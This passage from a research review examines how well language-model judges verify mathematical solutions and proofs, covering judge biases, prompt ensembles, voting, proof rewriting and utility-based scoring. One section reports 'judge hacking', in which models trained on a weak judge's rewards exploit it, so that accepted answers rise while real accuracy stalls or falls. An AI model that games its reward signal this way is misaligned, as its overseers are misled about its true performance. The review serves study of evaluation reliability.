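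Pandit and colleagues looked more closely at ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a middling judge whose scores imply that it accepts 97% of correct steps and detects 37% of wrong ones. One of the two failures they describe involves a solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro to a problem from the 2023 IMO shortlist. The solution made a general claim about polynomials but had proved it for only one input. The annotator objected that polynomials that are equal at one point need not have the same coefficients. For example, *x*² and *x* are both 1 when *x* is 1, but they are different polynomials. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning this gap.

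The other failure is the missing case in Claude Sonnet 4's solution to the problem about a number α. Neither failure shows that the judge needed to solve the problem. Anyone who knows what a polynomial identity is can see that checking one value doesn't prove it, even if they couldn't finish the proof themselves. Finding the missing case takes more work, because the judge has to list the possibilities, but still much less than finding a proof. Both look like failures to ask whether the evidence in a step covers everything the step claims, much like the double count of multiples of 6 and 8.

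Still, the judges' ranking roughly matches their ability to solve very hard mathematics problems. Pandit and colleagues cautiously suggest that a judge may need some minimum ability to solve problems. They also conclude that a judge may not need to match the best generators. The two conclusions are compatible because the minimum can be well below the level of the best generators.

But the evidence for a minimum is weak. Like other correlations across models, this one may only reflect general ability, and the comparison doesn't include the judges' solve rates on the benchmark's problems. Within a single judge, gpt-oss-120B, balanced F1 on steps rose from 61.5 at the lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at the highest. That gain doesn't settle the question either, because longer reasoning usually also helps a model solve problems.

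### Short answers and open-ended proofs

Zhou and colleagues found that harder problems make judges reject correct answers, while Pandit and colleagues found that weaker judges accept wrong steps. One reason these results can both hold is that the first study changed the problem and kept the judge, while the second changed the judge and kept the problems.

The kind of solution also affects which mistakes a judge makes. When a problem has a short answer, a judge that gets a different one has an obvious reason to reject the trace, even if its own answer is wrong. Most questions in *Hard2Verify* are open-ended, so the judge usually has no short answer to compare. It can only look for a flaw, and it accepts the solution if it finds none. A problem that is too hard for the judge then leads it to accept flawed solutions rather than reject correct ones.

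These invented numbers illustrate the contrast. One pair of judges, one strong and one weak, re-solves short-answer problems. The strong judge has a *p* of 0.9 and the weak judge 0.1, and both have a *c* of 0.2. Another pair looks for flaws in proofs. The strong judge objects to 80% of faulty proofs and 5% of correct ones, and the weak judge objects to 10% of faulty proofs and 3% of correct ones.

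| Method | Strong judge: acceptance | Strong judge: detection | Weak judge: acceptance | Weak judge: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-solving | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Looking for flaws | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

A weak judge rejects nearly everything if it re-solves the problem, and accepts nearly everything if it looks for flaws instead. Real judges seem to mix the two methods. The judge of the bag problem relied on its own answer, while the judge of GPT-4o's solution to the prime problem looked for a flaw and found none, although that problem also has a short answer.

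The strength of the generators probably contributes as well. Qwen2.5-72B was a judge in both studies, and its scores in *Hard2Verify* imply that it accepted 38 of the 42 correct solutions but rejected only 50 of the 158 faulty ones, or 32%. That rate falls between the 68% of wrong answers it rejected from weak generators and the 17% it rejected from strong ones in the other study. The solutions in *Hard2Verify* all come from three of the strongest models of 2025, so a weak judge's failures on these hard problems may be partly its usual response to strong generators.

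The explanation based on answer type is simple to test. About a fifth of the solutions in *Hard2Verify* answer questions that are not open-ended. If the explanation is right, weak judges should reject a larger share of the correct solutions in that fifth than in the rest. The sample would be small, since few of the solutions are free of errors.

### Fluent reasoning and capable authors

If judges accept strong generators' errors because the reasoning is convincing, hiding the reasoning should make those errors easier to reject. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models answer 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical. Ten judges then assessed the answers twice, once without the reasoning that led to them and once with it.

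The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that four of the judges accepted on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Tu and colleagues report wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers, so the percentages in the table are their figures divided by the share of answers that were wrong.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers alone | With its reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers alone | With its reasoning |
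|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 23 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 17 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 18 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 12 | 63 |

When judges saw only the answers, they rejected DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong ones more easily than those of the smaller Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek's became much harder to reject when the reasoning was included, even for judges that had handled Qwen's well. This is strong evidence that the strength of the model that wrote the solution affects the judge through the reasoning and not through the answer itself.

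Tu and colleagues also conclude that strong judges can sometimes make good use of reasoning. On Qwen3-8B's answers, Claude's agreement with the answer key rose from 75.8% to 84.0% when it saw the reasoning. But fewer than a quarter of those answers were right, so a judge could raise its agreement by rejecting more of them. Claude's acceptance rate for right answers fell from 91% to 56%, and its balanced accuracy fell from about 81% to 74%. DeepSeek-V3.1's balanced accuracy rose, but only from about 73% to 76%, much less than the 13-point rise in its agreement with the key.

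The effect occurs in mathematics as well as on factual questions. On a set of 140 answers to competition problems, half of them wrong, Qwen3-14B accepted 34% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it. GPT-4o was less affected, accepting 1% without the reasoning and 9% with it.

To find out what in the reasoning sways a judge, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth taking 365 days to orbit the Sun. When the sentences came at the start of the reasoning, the share of answers accepted fell from 91% to 61% for Qwen3-8B and from 49% to 18% for GPT-4o. When they came at the end, it fell only to 86% and 39%. The sentences had no bearing on whether the answers were right, so the judges were responding to how smoothly the text read. The figures combine right and wrong answers, though, so they don't show whether the judges became more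 accurate or just stricter.

Making one inserted sentence false lowered acceptance slightly further for both judges, but GPT-4o accepted more answers when all the inserted text was false (23%) than when only one sentence was (13%).

These judges had to reply with a single word, "certain" or "uncertain". A generative judge writes an analysis, which gives it more opportunity to notice an error. But the judge that accepted GPT-4o's claim about primes wrote an analysis that restated the claim.

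*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related bias on mathematics problems. Judges tended to favour the model that was better overall, even when its answer was wrong. They consistently identified which model was better on average, but using them to choose answers mostly failed to improve accuracy. Simple features of the text, such as how often each part of speech occurs, were enough to predict 70–75% of the verdicts. Much of the judges' behaviour is therefore consistent with recognising a good author without following the argument. This doesn't prove that they relied on style, because the better model may have a recognisable style as well as more right answers.

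### When verdicts become a training reward

When a judge helps select answers, each of its mistakes affects one selection. But a model trained by reinforcement learning with the judge's verdicts as its reward can learn to repeat whatever the judge wrongly rewarded.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested whether a judge without reference answers can train a model as well as an answer key. Their judge, which their company built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads a solution and outputs the probability that its final answer is correct, without writing an analysis. They adjusted its probabilities using about a thousand labelled answers, then left it unchanged. They trained the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and the table shows its accuracy on 500 separate competition problems.

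| Reward | Trained on all 5,584 problems | Trained on 1,758 hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 | not tested |
| Judge without references | 76.8 | 74.1 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 75.3 |

On the full set, the judge matched the answer key. The random reward produced almost no improvement, so the judge's verdicts were the source of the gain. On the hard problems, the judge fell 1.2 points short of the answer key, but that difference is within the noise (the margin runs from 2.9 points behind to 0.5 ahead), and each result comes from a single training run.

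"Hard" here means that Qwen3-1.7B solved a problem in at most three of eight attempts. The judge is a far larger model and may be able to solve such problems, so the experiment provides more evidence about training on rare successes than about judging problems the judge can't solve.

The judge's probabilities did get less accurate on these problems. It gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. With a cutoff of 50%, it accepted 65% of right answers and 9–10% of wrong ones. That detection rate is fairly good, but wrong answers were so common that about four in ten accepted answers were wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the overconfidence to adjusting the judge with labelled answers of mixed difficulty, and propose readjusting it with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

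The design of the reward may explain part of the shortfall. On the hard problems, the reward also included partial credit for the steps before the first error, up to half of the full reward. Right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, whereas the answer key gives 1 and 0. The judge placed the first error about halfway through failed attempts, so even if it had been certain they were wrong, they would have earned around 0.26. Training reinforces an answer according to how far its reward exceeds the average for the same problem, so a smaller gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers slows learning.

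Partial credit seems more useful as a supplement to the answer key. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, they all get zero under the key, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With the judge's partial credit added for failed attempts, accuracy reached 75.7%, slightly but not significantly higher than with the key alone.

Some evidence also suggests that the judge located real errors. Restarting 800 failed solutions just before the step the judge had flagged led to the right answer 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for restarts just after it. For steps chosen at random, the two rates were about the same.

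Training with weaker judges can fail even on easy problems. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics, using yes-or-no judges of up to 8 billion parameters in 12 model-judge pairings. As training went on, the judges accepted more answers, but accuracy on separate problems rose by no more than about 4 points in any pairing and fell with several judges.

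Wang asked whether the damage depends on the judge's own ability or on the gap between the judge and the model being trained. The better a judge was at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start, the less the model eventually exploited it (a rank correlation of −0.69). But 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations formally. Wang also recorded solve rates for only two of the judges, so the study can't show whether being able to solve the problems protects a judge.

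## Getting reliable verdicts from a judge that cannot solve the problem

A judge that accepts a faulty proof may not know enough mathematics to see the error, or it may fail to apply what it knows. Researchers can tell these apart by keeping the model fixed and changing how they use it. If it catches the error when they reword the request, give it more time to think or lay the proof out more clearly, it already had the ability. But few of these experiments checked whether the judge could solve the problem itself, so most of their results may not apply to problems it can't solve.

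### Small judges on olympiad proofs

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* compares six models as judges of olympiad proofs: the frontier models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the smaller open-weight models gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B. The proofs came from three human-graded sets, IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and ProofArena. The judges saw no reference solution or marking scheme. Where the human graders had given points, a proof counted as correct only if it had received full marks.

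Averaged over the proof sets and three different prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. The researchers also measured *self-consistency*, the share of proofs on which a judge gives the same verdict three times in a row. The small models trailed by up to 25 points on this measure. It is demanding, since a judge that rejects a faulty proof 80% of the time gives three matching verdicts on it only 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). But an inconsistent judge still detects the error on some of its attempts.

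The small models were less accurate mainly because they missed more errors. The paper treats "faulty" as the positive class, so it calls a missed error a false negative. On average, the small models accepted faulty proofs at a rate 13.3 percentage points higher than the frontier models did. The two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

The prompt made a difference for every model. The GIMO prompt, which requires a strict step-by-step evaluation, brought missed errors close to zero for most models. But it also made them reject correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy at high reasoning fell by 27.3 points. The researchers suspect that a judge working step by step overlooks parts of the proof that would resolve an apparent inconsistency. If so, that counts against the idea that a judge can check each step locally. However, strictness alone could also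 explain the rejections. A later step-by-step prompt from the same researchers tells the judge to ignore minor notational issues and report only genuine mathematical errors.

### Repeating the error and repairing the proof

Researchers who read gpt-oss-120B's verdicts on faulty proofs found two recurring failures. In one, the judge reproduced the flawed reasoning and approved it. For example, one proof combined inequalities in an invalid way, and the judge repeated the step without questioning it.

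At other times the judge silently repaired the proof. For example, a proof that *n*² + *n* is always even might cover only odd *n*, and a judge might supply the even case and accept the proof. In the published example, gpt-oss-120B made up a missing justification instead of objecting to an incomplete case analysis.

A judge that repeats a bad inference may be unable to detect the error. If it instead fills a gap in the proof with a sound argument, it has done more mathematics than the verdict required, and its mistake is to grade the proof it completed rather than the one it was given.

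### Twelve prompts and a vote

The researchers then looked for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120B find the errors it had missed. They took 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, 140 of them faulty, and had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each faulty proof using the reference solution and marking scheme. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and revised the prompts. A prompt got credit for an error only if the judge's objection matched GPT-5 Mini's description. In a separate query, gpt-oss-120B itself determined whether the two matched.

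The search produced 12 prompts that together found all but 3 of the 140 errors (the paper's introduction says 5). One prompt has the judge identify the premises of each step and check that the conclusion follows. Another has it look for a counterexample to every stated lemma. A third has it repair the proof and reject it if it needed repairs, which turns the judge's habit of repairing proofs into a way to find errors. No single prompt found nearly as many errors as the full set. The strictest, which tells the judge to presume that the proof is wrong, found 108.

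The total shows what the model can find, not how well it judges, because one success in 12 attempts was enough to count. A judge that rejected a proof whenever any of the prompts produced an objection would also reject many correct proofs. With some of these prompts used alone, the model rejected as many as 37.3% of correct proofs.

A second search therefore looked for a combination that would also accept correct proofs. The resulting combination calls the judge 12 times, five times with the same general grading prompt and once with each of seven specialised prompts. It accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls do, so the five general calls can reject a proof even if all seven specialised calls accept it.

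The choice of cutoff matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented rates, that each of 12 calls rejects a faulty proof 40% of the time and a correct one 15% of the time, all independently:

| Rule | Faulty proofs rejected | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One call decides | 40% | 15% |
| Reject if at least 7 of 12 object (a majority) | 16% | 0.1% |
| Reject if at least 5 of 12 object | 56% | 2% |
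| Reject if any of the 12 objects | 99.8% | 86% |

A majority vote makes this judge worse at finding errors. It misses an error more often than not, so the votes that miss the error usually outnumber the correct objections. Requiring five objections instead of a majority improves both rates.

With the 8-of-12 vote, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, ahead of both frontier models, and its self-consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The other small models improved too, although the researchers had tuned the prompts only on gpt-oss-120B. Two comparisons suggest that the variety of the prompts mattered. Merging all the prompts into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times did worse than the varied set, even when the researchers chose its cutoff after seeing the results.

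### Whether the small judges had the ability

The researchers conclude that the small models had the mathematical ability to verify the proofs but that ordinary prompts failed to bring it out. This seems right for many of the errors, since the same model found them with a different prompt. But the study did not measure whether each judge could solve each problem. The judges may have been able to solve some of the problems in which they missed errors, so the results don't show that a judge can check proofs it could not have found.

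Stronger models also contributed to the prompts, which Claude Code wrote using GPT-5 Mini's descriptions of the errors. Some of the 12 error-finding prompts contain mathematical hints. One includes a warning that a prime that divides *a* + *b* need not divide *b*. The prompt about lemmas includes a warning against claims about cutting a tree (a network without loops) into balanced parts, with a star-shaped tree as a counterexample. These hints show a judge where to look, but the prompts in the final vote are more general, so such hints probably don't explain the vote's gains.

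The comparison with frontier models is also uneven, because it compares 12 calls to a small model with a single call to a frontier model, which might also benefit from the varied prompts. The vote closed only part of the gap. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120B still accepted 14% of faulty proofs with the vote, while GPT-5.2 at high reasoning accepted 5% without it.

### Longer thinking and repeated short readings

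In Pandit and colleagues' tests on *Hard2Verify*, longer thinking raised balanced F1 by 13 points for gpt-oss-120B and 11 for gpt-oss-20B, while voting over short analyses barely helped the smaller model. At the lowest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120B led gpt-oss-20B by less than two points despite having six times as many parameters, so the smaller model gained far more from longer thinking than it would have from the extra size. Longer thinking also raised GPT-5's score from about 76 to 85.8.

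Pandit and colleagues suggest that voting did so little because checking a proof is a sequential task, so time spent on each step helps more than several rushed readings. Voting may also have done little because, if a short reading misses most of the errors, the majority will miss them too.

The proof-judge study also tested longer thinking on a sample of 400 proofs. For three of its four small models, the varied prompts raised balanced accuracy more than a higher reasoning setting did. The exception was gpt-oss-120B, the model used to develop the prompts. Combining the two methods worked better than longer thinking alone.

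The gain from longer thinking may come from better use of existing ability, since the model's parameters don't change, or from the judge using the extra time to work out its own solution. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the judge's solve rate at each thinking setting and its verdicts on the problems it still couldn't solve at the highest one.

Tools make it even harder to separate a judge's ability from its procedure. The judge in *AgentV-RL*, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, checks a solution forwards from the premises and backwards from the answer, and can run Python code for calculations. Given 128 solutions to each of 30 competition problems, it picked a correct one for 16 problems, compared with 11 for Qwen3-4B without the extra training. The training, the code and the two-way check all changed at once, so the gain could come from more ability, a better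 procedure or both.

### Rewriting the proof into self-contained parts

Other methods change what the judge has to read. Barkallah and colleagues, for example, use Pseudo-Formalization to rewrite proofs into modules. Before a module uses another module's conclusion, it must show that the other module's premises hold. Citations between modules may not form a loop, since that would make the proof circular.

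The rewriting limits how much the judge has to keep in view. If the parts of a module are at most *L* characters long and modules are nested at most *D* deep, the text for one call is at most about

*L*(*L* + *D* + 1)

characters long, however many modules the proof has. Models tend to do worse as their input grows, so a judge might catch an error in a short module that it would overlook in a long proof. Such a failure would concern attention more than mathematics.

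Judging a small part of the solution in each call doesn't explain the improvement by itself. When GPT-5.4 mini judged the original steps in *Hard2Verify* one at a time with the whole solution in view, each round took about as many calls per solution as judging the modules did (9.3 against 9.9). But it needed six rounds, or about 56 calls, to find as large a share of the errors as the ordinary judge found in one call.

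The method also depends on its final call, in which the model discards objections that are trivial or come from the rewriting, then grades the original steps again. When Barkallah and colleagues had the model accept every objection as true, the method did worse than the ordinary judge. So the model still needs mathematical judgment to tell serious objections from harmless ones.

Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 research mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, and tested the rewriting on them. With the rewriting, GPT-5.4 mini found more of these errors and raised fewer objections that matched no known error, but it still missed about 40% of the errors after eight runs. In a second test, on 35 of the papers, the rewriting also helped the smaller GPT-5.4 nano and the full GPT-5.4, so larger judges can fail to make full use of their ability too.

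The second test comes closer to judging what a model can't solve. Its proofs are attempts at problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute questions from their own research that no frontier model could solve at the time of release. The rewriting raised the share of errors that GPT-5.5 found from 54% to 66%, and combining the objections from several runs raised it to 71%. Without the rewriting, combining runs hardly changed the share, because the extra runs mostly found the same errors again. The clearer layout exposed errors that those runs missed.

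This is encouraging, but nobody measured GPT-5.5's solve rate on these problems, and other AI systems had solved some of them. Only 3 of the 16 proofs are correct, too few to estimate how often the judge accepts a correct one. With this method, the judge doesn't have to find a proof, but it still has to understand the definitions, restate the argument without changing it, and decide whether each short argument is valid.

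### Writing out every step

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, keeps the proof as it is and makes the judge write more. The judge has to expand each step into a detailed derivation that follows the writer's own route. It sorts what the derivation uses into statements from the proof itself (Γ), results from outside (Σ), and trivial background such as arithmetic (𝒯). A step with the assertion *a* is valid if

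Γ ∪ Σ ⊢ *a*,

where ⊢ means that *a* follows with only the background 𝒯 to help. The usual proof that √2 is irrational, for example, contains the step "*a*² is even, so *a* is even". Here Γ holds the facts that *a* is an integer and *a*² is even, and Σ holds the theorem that an integer with an even square is even. For every result in Σ, the judge has to give a proof or a precise source and explain why the result applies.

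Each step starts as open. It becomes verified when the derivation is complete, or flawed when the judge can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference. The judge then re-examines the supposed flaw, in case it is only a quibble. A proof passes if every step is verified, and fails if the judge confirms a flaw or if there is no progress for five rounds in a row.

Sun tested this using Codex 5.4, an OpenAI coding agent, on 21 proofs from an earlier round of First Proof, 11 valid and 10 flawed. A judge got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if it also identified a faulty step. The table gives averages over three runs.

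| Judge | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 76% |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 73% |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 86% |
| Codex 5.4, Sun's method | 8 | 10 | 86% |

Sun's method caught every flawed proof but did no better overall than reading one sentence at a time. The two methods' results differ on one valid and one flawed proof, far too few to show which is better.

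All three of the simpler judges accepted a flawed proof from Aletheia, an AI agent for research mathematics. The proof concerns a space *X* that covers another space *Y* twice. It uses a general rule that a quantity called the compactly supported Euler characteristic is twice as large for *X* as for *Y*. The rule sounds standard, and a similar one holds for finite spaces, but it fails for the infinite spaces in this proof. A judge that checks only whether the step follows from the rule will accept it, because *X* does cover *Y* twice. Sun attributes the simpler judges' mistake to unfamiliarity with the subject. The new method required the judge to find support for the rule, and the judge rejected the proof.

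The same demand for support explains why the judge rejected some valid proofs. One proof assumed that certain groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them, which specialists take for granted. The judge rejected the proof because it didn't justify this assumption, then accepted it after Sun supplied a reference solution and the problem's initial conditions. Two other proofs divided by quantities that can be zero under the stated definition, although experts assume they are positive. In these cases the judge lacked knowledge of the field's conventions, which is different from the ability to find a proof.

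The method may not have been necessary even for the hardest of these proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly with a simple prompt to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini's training included public material about First Proof. That is possible, but this test can't rule out that a stronger model with a well-worded prompt is enough.

Writing out a step often means proving a small part of the solution. A judge that can't do this leaves the step open and eventually rejects the proof, even if the proof is correct. With this method, the judge must therefore solve many small problems instead of the whole one, and know or look up the results they rely on.

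### Scoring a solution by what it helps to solve

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, show the model the problem and a proposed solution. Instead of asking it to inspect the reasoning, they have it solve a related question with a known answer. A correct solution should be more useful as an example than a wrong one.

If the problem is to count the integers below 100 that are divisible by 6 or 8, a related question might ask how many are divisible by 4 or 6. There are 24 multiples of 4 and 16 of 6, and 8 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 32. A model that imitates the double-counting trace will add 24 and 16 and get 40, while one that imitates a trace that subtracts the overlap will get 32.

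The score of a solution *C* is the share of right answers over all the related questions and attempts:

*U*(*C*) = (1/(*mT*)) × Σ *v*,

where *m* is the number of related questions, *T* is the number of attempts at each, and *v* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score measures whether the approach works, not whether each step is correct. The trace that counts 15 multiples of 6 instead of 16 has a sound method, so a model that imitates it could well answer the related question correctly. The faulty trace would then score as high as a perfect one.

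Son and colleagues tested the method on research-level problems written by mathematics faculty. Each problem came with nine model-written solutions, four right and five wrong, and one solution by an expert. When gpt-oss-120B scored the solutions as an ordinary judge, its top choice was correct 67.2% of the time, compared with 76.3% when it used the new method with a similar amount of compute. The ordinary judge scored the expert's solution above the average wrong solution on only 49% of the problems, compared with 83% for the new method. Experts often write tersely, and the researchers suspect that judges give too much credit for length and polish.

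To see why the methods disagreed, the researchers examined 112 wrong solutions that the ordinary judge had scored above average and the new method had scored below average. Of these, 71% left out steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument, and 69% contained incorrect reasoning. A solution with large gaps can look convincing but be of little use as an example.

Son and colleagues also compared the average scores of right and wrong solutions across levels of difficulty, measured by how often the model solved each problem in 64 attempts. Even on problems the model almost never solved, the ordinary judge gave right solutions higher scores on average, so a model can keep some ability to judge solutions to problems it can barely solve. But the difference shrank sharply as the problems got harder, while the new method's scores continued to separate right from wrong solutions much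 better.

The advantage disappears on easier problems. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20B's top choice was correct, in percent.

| Problems | Ordinary judge | Scoring by related questions |
|---|---|---|
| Research-level, written by faculty | 72.1 | 74.6 |
| Graduate-level, related questions from cited papers | 42.8 | 79.2 |
| Graduate-level, related questions written by a model | 45.0 | 72.1 |
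| Competition-level | 93.5 | 85.6 |

The two graduate-level results are less certain because models supplied the answers and the labels. On the competition problems, the model could often answer the related question regardless of which solution it had seen, so the scores were weak evidence of the solution's quality. The method would also fail if the related questions were so hard that no example helped. The model must be able to solve a similar problem with the right guidance, even if it can't solve the original.

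Someone also has to provide the related questions and their answers. The faculty authors received about $600 for each problem, including its related questions and written solutions. Son and colleagues acknowledge that getting such questions from experts can be nearly as hard as getting the answer to the original problem.
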